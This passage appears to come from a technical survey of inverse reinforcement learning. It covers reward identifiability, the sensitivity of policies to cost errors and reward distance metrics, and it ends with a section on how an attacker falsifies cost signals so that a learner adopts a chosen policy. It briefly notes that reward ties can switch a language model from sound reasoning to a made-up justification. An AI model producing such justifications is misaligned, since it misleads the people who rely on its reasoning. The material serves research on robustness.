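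| State and action | Reward with U = (0, 5) | Reward with U = (0, −5) |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, stay | −0.17 | 0.73 |
| State 1, move | −3.81 | 1.59 |
| State 2, stay | 1.63 | −1.63 |
| State 2, move | 3.88 | −3.88 |

With ordinary discounting, the best plan under the first reward is to go to state 2 and stay there, since the steady reward of 1.63 soon makes up for the loss from moving. Under the second reward, the best plan is to go to state 1 and stay there. An adviser concerned with the agent's long-term interests could watch it indefinitely without learning which state to recommend.

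## Observations and assumptions that remove the ambiguity

Cost functions that give the same policy in one situation often give different policies in another. An observer who can watch the same agent under a different horizon, discount factor or environment can therefore rule out some of the candidate cost functions. Otherwise the observer has to narrow them down by making assumptions, and the recovered cost function is only as reliable as those assumptions.

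### A shorter horizon or another discount factor

The vehicle figures below are original calculations, not published results. With an infinite horizon, every cost in the family Q(μ) gives the one-axis vehicle the same gain. An agent that always looks one step ahead applies the gains found earlier for one remaining step, which are (0, −0.168) for μ = 0 and (+0.080, −0.153) for μ = 5. When the vehicle starts at rest, the agent with μ = 5 therefore pushes it away from the origin.

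For a general μ, the one-step gain on position is about 0.016μ. An observer who measures this gain to within 0.01 knows μ to within about 0.6, whereas the infinite-horizon gain is consistent with any μ from −6.6 to 16.7. The observer can estimate μ this way only if they know that R = 0.5 and that the agent's cost stayed the same when its horizon changed.

A change in patience also separates the two costs. The potential term in Q(μ) cancels only at a discount factor of 0.9. At another discount factor γ̃, part of it remains, and the agent behaves as if its stage cost were

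[1 + μ(1 − 0.9/γ̃)]p² + v² + 0.5u²

With μ = 5 and γ̃ = 0.75, the weight on position is exactly zero. The gain is (0, −0.389), so the agent slows the vehicle but never brings it back to the origin. The agent with μ = 0 has a gain of (−0.132, −0.456) and returns the vehicle to the origin.

### Two agents with the same reward

Cao and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for soft-optimal agents in discrete problems. Suppose that two agents have the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Each policy gives the reward up to an unknown value function, v for one agent and ṽ for the other. Equating the two expressions for the reward gives

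λ log [π(a|s)/π̃(a|s)] = γE[v(s')] − v(s) − γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s')] + ṽ(s)

With n states and k actions, these are nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. Cao and colleagues call the pair of problems value-distinguishing if v or ṽ must be constant whenever the left-hand side is zero. For a value-distinguishing pair, either no reward fits both agents or exactly one does, up to an added constant.

In the earlier two-state system, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 leaves state 1 with probability 0.2 and state 2 with probability 0.5. Suppose the observer also sees an agent with the same reward that ignores the future and leaves state 1 with probability 0.6. In state 1, the log odds of moving are −1.39 for the patient agent and 0.41 for the impatient one. The difference of −1.8 must equal 0.9[v(2) − v(1)], so v(2) is 2 lower than v(1), and only a constant remains unknown. State 2 then provides a check, because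 the impatient agent must leave it with probability 0.14. If it does not, no single reward explains both agents, so either they want different things or the model of their behaviour is wrong.

The two problems must also differ enough. In this example, the effect of errors in the probabilities grows roughly in proportion to 1/(γ − γ̃). With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, an error of 1 per cent in the ratio of the two staying probabilities can move the estimate of v(2) − v(1) by about 0.9. Cao and colleagues tested discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25 on the random system described earlier. All six starting points now led to the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large as with one discount factor. This was an easy case because the discount factors were far apart and the policies were exact.

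A single agent can supply the comparison if its reward stays constant and it has a fixed deadline, because its policy changes as the deadline approaches. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer who knows the final reward can identify the rest up to a constant under two conditions. There must be a time at which the agent could be in any state, and its possible action sequences must produce n linearly independent patterns of time spent in the states. The first condition fails if, for example, the system alternates between two groups of states whatever the agent does. Adding c to every reward in one group and subtracting c/γ from every reward in the other then does not change the agent's behaviour.

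### When two discount factors are not enough

In the scalar linear-quadratic problem, one agent's policy narrows the possible quadratic coefficients to a line. A different discount factor changes the line's slope, so the lines of two agents with different discount factors meet at one point. Cao and colleagues prove this for one state and one control, but they remark that varying the discount factor is always enough in linear-quadratic problems. The remark does not hold for the vehicle if the cost may contain products of x and u.

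To see why, write p₀ for the present position and p₁ and p₂ for the next two. The present control affects p₂ but not p₁, so the quantity

p₀² − (γ + γ̃)p₁² + γγ̃p₂²

depends only on the present state and control, apart from noise. It is a potential term at both discount factors. At γ the potential is p₀² − γ̃p₁², and at γ̃ it is p₀² − γp₁². Adding a small multiple of it to the stage cost therefore changes neither policy. A third discount factor would remove this ambiguity. Excluding products of x and u also removes it, because p₂² contains such products. That is why two discount factors were enough to separate μ = 0 from μ = 5.

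In a discrete problem with unchanged transition probabilities, observing a second agent with a different discount factor is enough if, for every nonconstant function of the next state, there is at least one state where the function's expected value depends on the action. Cao and colleagues show that the same condition determines whether one policy identifies a reward that depends only on the state, so an observer who knows that the reward has this form doesn't need a second agent when the condition holds.

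### Environments that the observer chooses

The agents discussed so far chose partly at random. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers agents that always act optimally and separates two sources of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity comes from changes to the reward that never affect behaviour, namely adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number. Experimental ambiguity arises when two rewards lead to the same behaviour in a particular environment but would lead to different behaviour in another. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can freely set the transition probabilities can reduce experimental ambiguity to any desired level.

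Their method applies to rewards that depend only on the state, and it begins with a knockout tournament. In each of two paired states, the agent can stay or move to the other, so its choice shows which state has the higher reward. One experiment can contain n/2 such pairs, and about log₂ n experiments find the best state. A similar tournament finds the worst. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying for ever and a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α or to the best with probability 1 − α. The observer repeatedly halves the range of α to find the value at which the agent is indifferent. This search is separate for each state, but the same experiments serve all of them. The results place each reward on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best.

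The number of experiments grows only as log(n/ε) for n states and an accuracy of ε. With 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 27 are enough. No series of experiments can rule out a constant reward. The method depends on the agent never making a mistake. In the last experiments, the agent chooses between nearly equal options, where a real agent is most likely to err, and one wrong choice sends the search into the wrong half of the range.

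Most experimenters can change only some features of the environment, such as the walls of a maze. If a mouse always takes the shortest route to location x and passes location y on the way, y may be worthless or merely less attractive than x. Adding a wall that makes the route to x much longer than the route to y can show which is true.

For restricted experiments of this kind, Amin and Singh propose choosing the environment that guarantees the largest reduction in the volume of remaining rewards. If the best strategy guarantees a certain reduction in N experiments, this greedy rule comes within ε of it in at most N ln(V/ε) experiments, where V bounds the initial volume. They tested the rule on a 10 × 10 maze in which one location was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Without repeated experiments, even their best estimate had an average maximum error above 5.

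### Learning only from mistakes

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a learner that acts for a person in a series of tasks it does not choose. Each task has a known reward, such as one for parking a car. The person also has a hidden reward that is the same in every task, such as a concern for other drivers. The learner proposes a policy, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour only if the proposal falls short by more than ε.

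The learner keeps an ellipsoid of possible hidden rewards and acts as if its centre were the truth. After a mistake, it knows that the demonstrated policy is better than its own by more than ε under the true reward, although under the central one it is not. This gives a linear inequality that rules out at least half of the ellipsoid. The learner encloses the rest in a new, smaller ellipsoid and continues. For d unknown rewards between −1 and 1, the number of mistakes is at most

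2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

whatever the order of the tasks. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1 this comes to about 1,065, so the guarantee is loose. Amin and colleagues also prove that in the worst case every algorithm makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d log(1/ε).

A learner can stop making mistakes without having identified the reward. If the same task keeps returning, the learner can copy the first demonstration forever and learn nothing more. The reward is known to within ε only once no possible task could produce another mistake. Even then, it is determined only up to an added constant. Its scale is fixed because the person weighs the hidden reward against task rewards in known units.

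Amin and colleagues also examine an intermediate case in which the environment is fixed and the learner can vary only the task reward. They form a matrix X with one column for each of K policies, showing how the policy divides its discounted time among the states. They then subtract the average column and call the d-th largest singular value the spread. With suitable task rewards, on the order of d² log(d/ε) rounds bring the error in every hidden reward below

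ε√((K − 1)/2) / spread(X)

If the spread is zero, some change in the hidden reward adds the same amount to the value of every policy, and no choice of task reward can reveal that change. If the spread is positive but small, the bound is weak. Using a small, varied subset of the policies can improve the bound, since K can otherwise be very large.

### Assumptions in place of evidence

When further observations are impossible, researchers restrict the class of costs. Normalisation, the mildest restriction, excludes only rescaled copies of the same cost, which all predict the same optimal behaviour. After normalisation, the weights of two agents cannot be compared in absolute terms, because the normalised costs do not show which agent has more at stake.

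Assuming that R is known is just as harmless with one control, because a wrong value only rescales Q. But with several controls, a wrong R can mislead the observer about the agent's priorities. An observer of the three-axis vehicle who assumes R = 0.5I can conclude that the agent cares equally about all three axes when it actually cares far more about the first. This mistake has no consequences until something forces the agent to choose between the axes, such as a limit on total thrust.

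The assumption that rewards depend only on the state has the advantage that behaviour can contradict it. In the two-state system, the probabilities in state 1 would require v(1) to exceed v(2) by 1.54, while those in state 2 would require the values to be equal, so no reward that depends only on the state fits.

A preference for simple costs gives no such warning. A rule that minimises the number of nonzero weights selects μ = 0 from the family Q(μ) whatever the true value of μ, as does the preference for even weights described earlier. If the true value is 5, the selected cost predicts that the one-step gain on position is zero instead of +0.080.

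### Rewards that change over time

Such preferences matter most when the reward may change at every step, because each step then adds a new set of unknowns. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies two priors for this case, both with soft-optimal agents and a finite horizon.

The first prior is that the reward changes rarely. The algorithm starts at the end of the horizon and extends an interval backwards for as long as one constant reward can explain the policy. It then starts another interval. Shehab and colleagues prove that this produces the smallest possible number of switches. (One step of the proof changes the reward only at the end of an interval, so the reward is no longer constant. Adding the same potential term at every step of the interval repairs this.)

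The theorem does not guarantee that the recovered reward or switching times are the true ones. Because each interval extends as far back as possible, the algorithm places each switch, counted from the end, at the earliest time that any explanation allows, and the true switch may have come later. If the agent's preferences drift gradually, a few abrupt changes are the wrong description, although noisy data may still be consistent with it.

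Noise also hides real switches. In a test with a 5 × 5 grid, 50 time steps and five true switches, the algorithm found all five when given either the exact policy or 8 million trajectories. It found an average of 3.5 from 1 million trajectories and only 1.1 from 200,000. Shehab and colleagues regard this as a sensible preference for simpler explanations when data are scarce. But someone who reads the 200,000-trajectory result as a history of the agent's preferences would miss most of the changes.

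Their other prior is that the reward at every step is a weighted sum of a few features, which the observer does not know in advance. A matrix whose columns are the rewards at successive times therefore has low rank. This prior excludes rewards that vary over time in many independent ways. Minimising rank directly is hard, so they minimise the sum of the singular values, a standard convex substitute. Even when the assumption is true, the features are not unique, because different sets of features can span the same rewards. Shehab and colleagues therefore had to align the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them.

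They tested whether the low-rank reward predicts behaviour in new grids, one with added walls and one with states that are hard to leave. The scores are log-likelihoods of the true agent's behaviour, so values closer to zero are better:

| Policy | Added walls | Hard-to-leave states |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Optimal for the low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
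| Old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Optimal for a reward with drifting weights | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Optimal for one constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The true reward in this test changed over time. The method that assumed a constant reward did worse in both new grids than keeping the old policy, even though it had the true features. The low-rank method did well, but its assumption was correct in this test because the true reward had only two features.

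### Recovering enough to act well in a game

Sometimes the observer needs to learn only enough about the reward to make good decisions. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) takes this approach to games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds. The follower's reward is a weighted sum of d known features. The follower chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(η × the follower's average reward for that action against the leader's policy), where η is known.

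For a fixed leader policy, subtracting the average features of one of the follower's k actions from those of each other action gives a matrix with k − 1 rows and d columns. The follower's behaviour determines all the weights if and only if this matrix has rank d, which requires k to be at least d + 1.

In an example constructed for this report, a ranger patrols the north or the south of a park with equal probability. The visitor may be a poacher, who gains 1 by avoiding the ranger and loses 1 by meeting him, or a tourist with the opposite rewards. With η = 1, both types go to each area half the time, so further observation under this patrol cannot distinguish them. If the ranger always patrols the north, the poacher goes there with probability 0.12 and the tourist with probability 0.88. To keep the visitor out of the north, the ranger has to know the visitor's type.

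Bergerault and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the leader cares only about its own result. In some games, if the observer sees responses to only one leader policy, no algorithm can reliably bring the leader's loss below a fixed positive level, however much data it has. They solve this by varying the leader's policy. After an initial exploration phase, their algorithm estimates the weights by maximum likelihood and repeatedly chooses the policy whose response should reveal most about the directions in weight space that are still uncertain. The leader's loss then falls roughly as 1/√K after K further interactions, and they prove that no method can do better than this rate in the worst case. Some weights may remain unknown, but only if they don't affect the follower's response to any leader policy.

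The guarantee requires an exploration phase whose length grows exponentially with η times the bound on the size of the weights. A follower that almost always takes its best action reveals little about how strongly it prefers that action. In simulations of an anti-poaching problem with 50 random seeds, the active method roughly matched or outperformed every alternative, including some that observed play at a known equilibrium. The theory covers games with a single simultaneous choice per round, not games whose state changes over time. It also assumes that the follower responds to each policy according to its actual reward. A follower that recognised the probing could behave as if it had a different reward.

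## When similar costs give similar policies, and when they do not

An estimated or falsified cost is seldom exactly equivalent to the true one, so it matters how much harm a small error does. That depends on how one measures the error. Two costs can be close in their parameters, in the cost signals they give on a particular set of data, or in the policies they produce. They can also be close in the sense that acting on one of them loses little under the other. Researchers call this loss regret: the true cost of the chosen policy minus the true cost of the best one. Costs that are close in one of these senses may be far apart in another, as several small examples show. (The numerical examples are original calculations except where a source is named.)

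### Four kinds of closeness

Suppose a learner receives cost signals from the scalar system x_next = x + u, but only while the optimal controller is running. Every record then has u = −0.618x, so the true stage cost x² + u² equals 1.382x². The stage cost 0.618x² + 2u² has the same value on every record. A learner that adopts it therefore fits the data exactly, but the controller that minimises this cost has a gain of −0.42 instead of −0.618.

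The loss from this mistake is moderate. From a start at x = 1, the true total cost rises from 1.618 to 1.768, or by 9 per cent, although the gain is off by almost a third. By the completed square found earlier, each step with a wrong gain K̂ adds

(K̂x − Kx)'W(K̂x − Kx)

to the true cost. The loss is therefore roughly quadratic in the error of the gain, and halving a small error cuts the loss to about a quarter.

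Distance between parameters is just as unreliable. The one-axis vehicle has equivalent costs with very different weights. Conversely, the weights (0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.03) on x² and u² are only 0.02 apart, but they give the scalar system gains of −0.618 and −0.434. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme case for discrete problems. If not all policies have the same value under a reward r, then εr and −εr are almost identical for small ε but rank policies in opposite orders.

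### Why the LQR policy varies smoothly

For any fixed true cost in the linear-quadratic class, a sufficiently small change in the weights produces a small change in the policy. If the state weight in the scalar example rises by 10 per cent, from 1 to 1.1, the gain changes by 2.6 per cent, from −0.618 to −0.634. Using the new gain raises the true total cost by only 0.05 per cent.

The weights affect the gain in two steps. A change of ΔQ and ΔR first alters the matrix P of the future cost. To first order the change is

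ΔP ≈ Σ γ^i (A_c^i)'(ΔQ + K'ΔR K)A_c^i, with A_c = A + BK and i running from 0 upwards

This is the extra cost of continuing with the old policy. Adjusting the policy reduces this cost only to second order, because the old policy was optimal. The sum is finite because the controller brings the rescaled system to rest. In the scalar example, P rises by 1.17 for each extra unit of state weight.

The second step goes from P to the gain. In each state the controller minimises a quadratic function of u, whose curvature is proportional to R + γB'PB. This matrix is positive definite, so exactly one u minimises the function, and a small change in the function moves that u only slightly.

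### Huang and Zhu's bounds

Huang and Zhu turn this argument into explicit inequalities. Their Proposition 1 bounds the change in P by a constant times the change in Q plus another constant times the change in R. Theorem 1 then bounds the change in the gain by the changes in P and R. Theorem 2 bounds the change in the offset by the changes in R, P and h, where h is the linear part of the future cost. Combined, for small changes, the results are

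‖ΔK‖ ≤ Γ₁Γ₃‖ΔQ‖ + (Γ₂Γ₃ + Γ₄)‖ΔR‖

‖Δk‖ ≤ (Γ₁Γ₈ + Γ₁Γ₃Γ₆Γ₉)‖ΔQ‖ + [Γ₇ + Γ₂Γ₈ + (Γ₄ + Γ₂Γ₃)Γ₆Γ₉]‖ΔR‖ + Γ₅Γ₉‖Δq‖

The constants Γ₁ to Γ₉ depend only on the system, the discount factor and the true cost. Γ₁ and Γ₂ contain the factor 1/(1 − γρ²), where ρ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of A + BK, so they are large when the controller is slow to bring the state to rest. Γ₃, Γ₄, Γ₇, Γ₈ and Γ₉ are inversely proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of R, so the bounds are also weaker when the penalty on control is small.

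The bounds apply only when ‖R⁻¹‖ < 1, because Γ₂ divides by 1 − ‖R⁻¹‖ and the limit on how large the changes may be contains the same factor. In Huang and Zhu's own vehicle example, R = 0.5I, so the factor is −1. The limit is then negative, and Proposition 1 covers no change at all. In the scalar example with R = 1, the factor is zero. Multiplying every weight by 10 would make it positive in both examples without altering the policy. The restriction therefore comes from the proof, which replaces ‖R⁻¹ΔR‖ with ‖R⁻¹‖, and not from the control problem. Without that step, the denominator would be 1 − ‖R⁻¹ΔR‖, which is close to 1 for small changes.

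Γ₁ has a separate fault when the discount factor γ is below 1/2, because its factor 4γ² is then below 1. In a scalar system with such a γ, the true rate of change of P is 1/(1 − γ(A + BK)²), which exceeds Γ₁, its intended upper bound. Local continuity still holds because it follows from the formula for ΔP.

One part of the result does apply to the vehicle. When q = 0 and k = 0, the constants Γ₆, Γ₇ and Γ₈ vanish, leaving ‖Δk‖ ≤ Γ₅Γ₉‖Δq‖. The constant Γ₅Γ₉ is about 13. The actual rate is at most 0.40, so the bound is correct but about thirty times too large.

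The combined inequality gives a lower bound on the falsification an attacker needs, although Huang and Zhu describe it as an upper bound. It limits how far the policy can move for each unit of falsification, so reaching a distant policy takes at least a certain amount. Because the constants are so large, this minimum is much smaller than what an attacker would actually need.

### Flat costs and distant resting points

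Even when a policy varies smoothly with the cost, a small change in the cost can change the policy a lot. A lemma that Huang and Zhu use in their proofs shows that if the slope of a function changes by at most ε and its curvature is at least α, its lowest point moves by at most ε/α. Where the curvature is small, a small change in slope can move the lowest point far.

Take two independent copies of the scalar system, with no discounting and the stage cost

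x₁² + 0.001x₂² + u₁² + u₂²

The controller brings both coordinates to zero. Adding the linear term −0.02x₂ to the cost makes the second coordinate settle at 10 instead, because 0.001x₂² − 0.02x₂ is lowest there. It approaches 10 slowly, covering about 3 per cent of the remaining distance at each step.

This change would be hard to notice in the cost signals. If all states and controls in the data are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average cost is about 1 and the linear term never exceeds 0.02, or 2 per cent of the average. If they range from −10 to 10, the quadratic terms grow a hundredfold and the linear term only tenfold, so the same falsification is at most 0.2 per cent of the average. Such percentages, including the 2.3 per cent in Huang and Zhu's vehicle attack, depend heavily on which states the data contain.

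The true cost of resting at 10 is only 0.1 per step, so the regret is small. But the difference may matter a lot to someone who cares where the system ends up, perhaps because there is an obstacle at 10. A flat cost usually means its designer did not expect the coordinate to matter.

### Near ties between actions

Action values in a Markov decision process also change smoothly with the costs. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) proves that changing each cost by at most δ changes each action value by at most δ/(1 − γ). *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives the same bound for a wider class of state and action spaces.

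The optimal action lacks this smoothness. When two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either of them the only optimal one. Xu constructs such a change by raising the value of one tied action by ε and working backwards through Bellman's equation to find the reward that produces the new values. This reward differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε. Choosing evenly among m tied actions does not restore smoothness, because the probability of the favoured action still jumps from 1/m to 1. In the linear-quadratic problem, the bowl shape rules out such ties.

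Away from ties, the policy does not respond to small changes at all. If the best action in every state is ahead of the next by at least g, no change of less than

(1 − γ)g/2

in the individual rewards can alter the policy. In the earlier two-state system where the agent always stays, g is 1 and γ is 0.9, which gives the margin of 0.05 found there. With γ = 0.99, the same lead would protect against changes of only 0.005.

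Huang and Zhu use this reasoning to define a robust region for each policy an attacker might want to teach. The region is a ball around the true cost. Its radius is (1 − γ) times the distance from the true action values to the nearest values that make the target policy optimal. To succeed, an attacker must push the cost outside this ball. The radius is positive for every policy other than the optimal one, but it can be tiny if the true action values are nearly tied.

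The policy can change abruptly without a large increase in regret. If a learned reward is within δ of the true one for every state and action, the value of every policy is off by at most δ/(1 − γ), so the policy that is optimal for the learned reward loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) under the true one. Near a tie, the agent may switch to a completely different action, but the two actions are worth almost the same.

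The switch matters when the actions differ in some way that the reward leaves out. Xu applies this to language models that earn a reward only for a correct final answer. Sound reasoning and a made-up justification then earn the same reward, and a tiny change in the reward can switch the model from one to the other. The theorem shows that this can happen at a tie. That ties cause the failures seen in practice is a separate empirical claim, which Xu supports mostly by reinterpreting other researchers' experiments.

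Xu also proves that an entropy bonus restores continuity, though the resulting policy sometimes chooses worse actions. The amount of smoothing depends on the temperature λ. Suppose two actions tie and the reward for one rises by 0.01. At λ = 0.1, the probability of choosing it rises from 0.5 to 0.525. At λ = 0.001, it rises to more than 0.9999. A soft-optimal policy with a low temperature is therefore continuous but can change nearly as abruptly as an optimal one.

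### Nearly the right model of the agent

An observer may also be slightly wrong about how the agent chooses. Skalse and Abate ask whether a mostly accurate model of the agent is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward. Earlier studies that they review suggest it may not be. Chan and colleagues (2021) found experimentally that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, although the errors shrink as the model improves. Freedman and colleagues (2020) showed that a mistake about which options the agent had can be catastrophic. Learning the model and the reward together does not avoid the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that this approach always admits degenerate solutions when the learner prefers simple joint explanations.

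The effect of a wrong discount factor depends on how much ambiguity remains in the cost. In the scalar system with R known to be 1, very little ambiguity remains. If the agent does not discount but the observer assumes γ = 0.9, the observer infers a state weight of 1.18 instead of 1. With the correct discount factor, this weight gives a gain of −0.646, compared with the agent's actual gain of −0.618.

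In the two-state system the same kind of mistake can reverse the conclusion. Consider again the soft-optimal agent that stays in state 1 with probability 0.8 and in state 2 with probability 0.5. Its discount factor is 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.8. For any function v, the observer can explain the policy by the reward

log π(a|s) + v(s) − 0.8E[v(s')]

At the correct discount factor, this reward equals log π plus a potential term plus 0.1E[v(s')]. With v = (0, 10), the last term is a bonus of 1 for every step that ends in state 2. The best plan under this reward is to go to state 2 and stay there, but every reward inferred with the correct discount factor favours state 1.

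If the observer's discount factor is off by only 0.01, v = (0, 100) has the same effect. Because behaviour places no limit on v, any error in the discount factor, however small, can cause harm. The data alone do not keep v small, though a rule that favours small rewards usually would.

Confusing a soft-optimal agent with a Boltzmann-rational one does less damage. The extra term in the Boltzmann-rational reward, −log(max π(·|s)) at unit temperature, always lies between zero and the logarithm of the number of actions. In state 2 of the example, however, the even split between staying and moving implies under the Boltzmann-rational model that neither action is better. Under the soft-optimal model, moving to state 1 and staying there is worth 4.2 more than staying in state 2 forever.

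### Distances between rewards

A useful distance between two rewards should predict the regret from using one in place of the other. The STARC metrics (for "standardised reward comparison") of Skalse and colleagues do this in three steps. The first removes potential terms and any dependence on the next state that averages out. One way is to choose a fixed policy, compute its value function V, and replace the reward by

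E[r(s,a,s') − V(s) + γV(s')]

The second step divides the result by its size, which removes the scale. The third measures an ordinary distance between the two standardised rewards.

In the example with one state and two actions, if the fixed policy chooses both actions with equal probability, the first step subtracts the average reward. Rewards of (1, 0.9) and (1, 0.1) become (0.05, −0.05) and (0.45, −0.45). Both standardise to (0.71, −0.71), so the distance between them is zero. The rewards (0.9, 1) differ from (1, 0.9) by only 0.1 in each entry, but they standardise to the opposite vector, at the maximum distance of 2.

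Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also prove that if the second reward favours a switch from one policy to another, the loss under the first reward is at most a constant times the distance, times the gap between the best and worst policies under the first reward. Some such switch always loses at least a smaller constant times the same product. Any other distance with both properties can differ from a STARC metric only by bounded factors.

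A STARC metric had a correlation of 0.856 with regret in a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards, using random problems with 32 states and 4 actions. EPIC, an earlier distance that does not use the transition probabilities, had a correlation of 0.778. Choosing a different norm raised the STARC metric's correlation to 0.873.

These guarantees concern regret relative to the difference in reward between the best and worst policies. In the example with (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), choosing the wrong action loses only 0.1 per step, but that is the entire difference. The standard is also stricter than many uses require, because two rewards with the same best policy can be far apart if they rank bad policies differently. The calculation needs the true reward, so researchers can use it to test a method on known problems, but an observer cannot use it to find how far a particular inferred reward is from the unknown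 true one.

### Low error and high regret

Researchers judge most reward-learning methods by their average error on data. Suppose three actions have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the third appears only once in a thousand records. Learned rewards of 1, 0.5 and 2 have a mean squared error of only 0.004, but an agent that optimises them always takes the third action and gets a true reward of 0, the lowest of the three. Optimisation favours actions whose learned rewards are too high, and such errors are most likely to remain where data are scarce.

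Bounds on regret therefore combine the error with a measure of coverage, which is how well the data represent the actions the new policy will take. Here the new policy takes the third action a thousand times as often as it appears in the data, so the error on that action can be as large as √(1000 × 0.004) = 2, which is its actual value. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a bound of this type for models trained on a learned reward with a penalty for moving away from their starting point. The coverage factor in the bound can be infinite even when the error is small, so the method focuses on choosing which outputs to label.

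Large errors can also be harmless. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) study one-step decisions in which the reward may contain an arbitrary term that depends on the situation but not on the action. Because this term cannot affect the choice, they subtract the average over actions in each situation and show that the remaining error, together with coverage, bounds the regret. Fitting differences between the rewards of two actions removes the term automatically, but this is not always better, because for linear models the differences can be noisier to fit than the rewards.

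Coverage also gets worse during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) examines language models trained with a reward model that was fitted to the outputs of an early policy. As the policy changes, the old data represent its outputs less and less well. Periodically refitting the reward model, with more weight on examples that the current policy is likely to produce, improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. Reweighting cannot help with outputs that are missing from the data.

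Coverage also matters in the opposite direction, when an observer infers a reward from an estimated policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bounds the error in the reward by the errors in the estimated policy and action values, with the policy error multiplied by coverage constants and 1/(1 − γ). Rare actions are difficult because the inferred reward depends on the logarithm of their probability. If an action has a probability of 0.001 and the observer estimates 0.002, the estimated policy is almost correct, but at unit temperature the inferred reward for that action is off by 0.69.

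## Falsifying the cost of a linear-quadratic learner

An accidental error in the cost may or may not lead a learner to a bad policy. An attacker can choose the error so that the learner adopts one policy in particular. Huang and Zhu look for the smallest change to a quadratic cost that makes a given target policy optimal. In their vehicle example, the ambiguity in the weights makes the attack only slightly smaller, but it gives the false cost a form that a simple check would miss. (Results below with no named source are original calculations.)

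### Two learners and what the attacker can change

The batch learner works from a fixed record of states, controls, cost signals and next states. It estimates A and B by least squares, fits Q, R, q and a constant to the cost signals, and computes the optimal policy for the estimated system and cost. The fit keeps Q positive semidefinite and R above a small positive limit.

The attacker has a copy of the record and can replace every cost signal before the learner sees it, but does not change the states or controls. The attacker repeats the learner's regression and gets the same estimates of A and B. Huang and Zhu point out that these estimates are more useful to the attacker than the true matrices, because the learner will plan with the estimates. They say the attacker knows only the record, but the calculation also requires the learner's discount factor.

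All the false signals must come from a single quadratic cost:

c† = x'Q†x + q†'x + u'R†u + constant

The learner's regression then fits them without error and, if the data are varied enough, recovers exactly the false parameters. For the vehicle described below, there are 34 parameters, including the constant, and the record has 400 steps.

The online learner uses adaptive dynamic programming (ADP), which estimates neither the system nor the cost parameters. For its current policy it estimates F(x, u), the total expected cost of applying u in state x and following the policy afterwards. F is quadratic, and each step supplies an equation that is linear in its coefficients, apart from the effect of noise:

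cost signal = F(x, u) − γF(x_next, Kx_next + k)

Once the estimate has settled, the learner switches to the policy that minimises F in every state, then repeats the process. The online attacker knows the system and receives everything the learner receives. Before learning begins, the attacker computes one false cost, and at each step it replaces the true signal with the value of that cost. The signals affect the learner only through the equation above, so the learner improves its policy as if the false cost were the real one.

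### Finding the nearest false cost

Call the target policy u = K†x + k†. With known A and B, the attacker minimises

‖Q† − Q‖ + ‖R† − R‖ + ‖q† − q‖

where the first two norms are Frobenius norms, subject to

P = Q† + γA'PA − K†'(R† + γB'PB)K†

(R† + γB'PB)K† = −γB'PA

h = q† + γ(A + BK†)'h

2(R† + γB'PB)k† = −γB'h

with P and Q† positive semidefinite and R† positive definite. The first two constraints are the Riccati equation and the gain formula, and the other two do the same for the linear part of the future cost and the offset.

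Fixing the gain makes every equation linear in the unknowns Q†, R†, q†, P and h, as in the earlier search for equivalent costs. The problem is therefore convex, and standard software can solve it. The batch attacker solves the same problem with the estimated A and B, but minimises the change in the recorded cost signals instead of the parameters.

The constraints have no solution if the target gain fails the existence conditions discussed earlier. This cannot happen if the attacker keeps the original gain and changes only the offset, because the true Q and R already make that gain optimal.

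### Why more equivalent costs cannot make the attack larger

The size of the attack is the distance from the true cost to the set of costs that make the target policy optimal. Adding costs to this set gives the attacker more candidates, so the distance can only fall or stay the same.

In the earlier attack on the scalar system, whose true weights are both 1, a gain of −0.5 required a control weight twice the state weight. Doubling the control weight is a total change of 1. An attacker who can also change the state weight can halve it instead, for a total change of only 0.5. (By straight-line distance, the nearest pair was 0.6 and 1.2. Adding up the separate changes favours leaving some parameters untouched.)

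The attacker's gain depends on where the additional costs lie. A large family of equivalent costs doesn't help if every member is farther from the true cost than the best cost outside the family. We also can't use this argument to rank different systems. A system with six dimensions of ambiguity may be harder to attack than one with two, because neither system's set of false costs contains the other's.

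### When there is no nearest cost

Huang and Zhu state that the objective is strictly convex and that a unique nearest cost therefore exists whenever the constraints have a solution. But the objective is a sum of norms, which is convex but not strictly convex, and a nearest cost may not exist or may not be unique even when the constraints have a solution.

In the scalar system without discounting, suppose the attacker keeps the gain of −0.618 and wants the state to settle at 1 instead of 0. The costs that achieve this are

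s(x² − 2x + u²)

for any positive s. For s between 0 and 1, the two weights change by 1 − s each and the linear term by 2s, so the total change is 2 whatever the value of s. No single cost is nearest.

For the state to settle at 2, the linear term must become −4sx, which makes the total change 2 + 2s. The attacker can bring the total change arbitrarily close to 2 by shrinking s, but cannot reach 2, because that would require the zero cost. Minimising the sum of the squared norms would remove the first problem, and a lower limit on R, which the batch learner imposes anyway, would remove the second.

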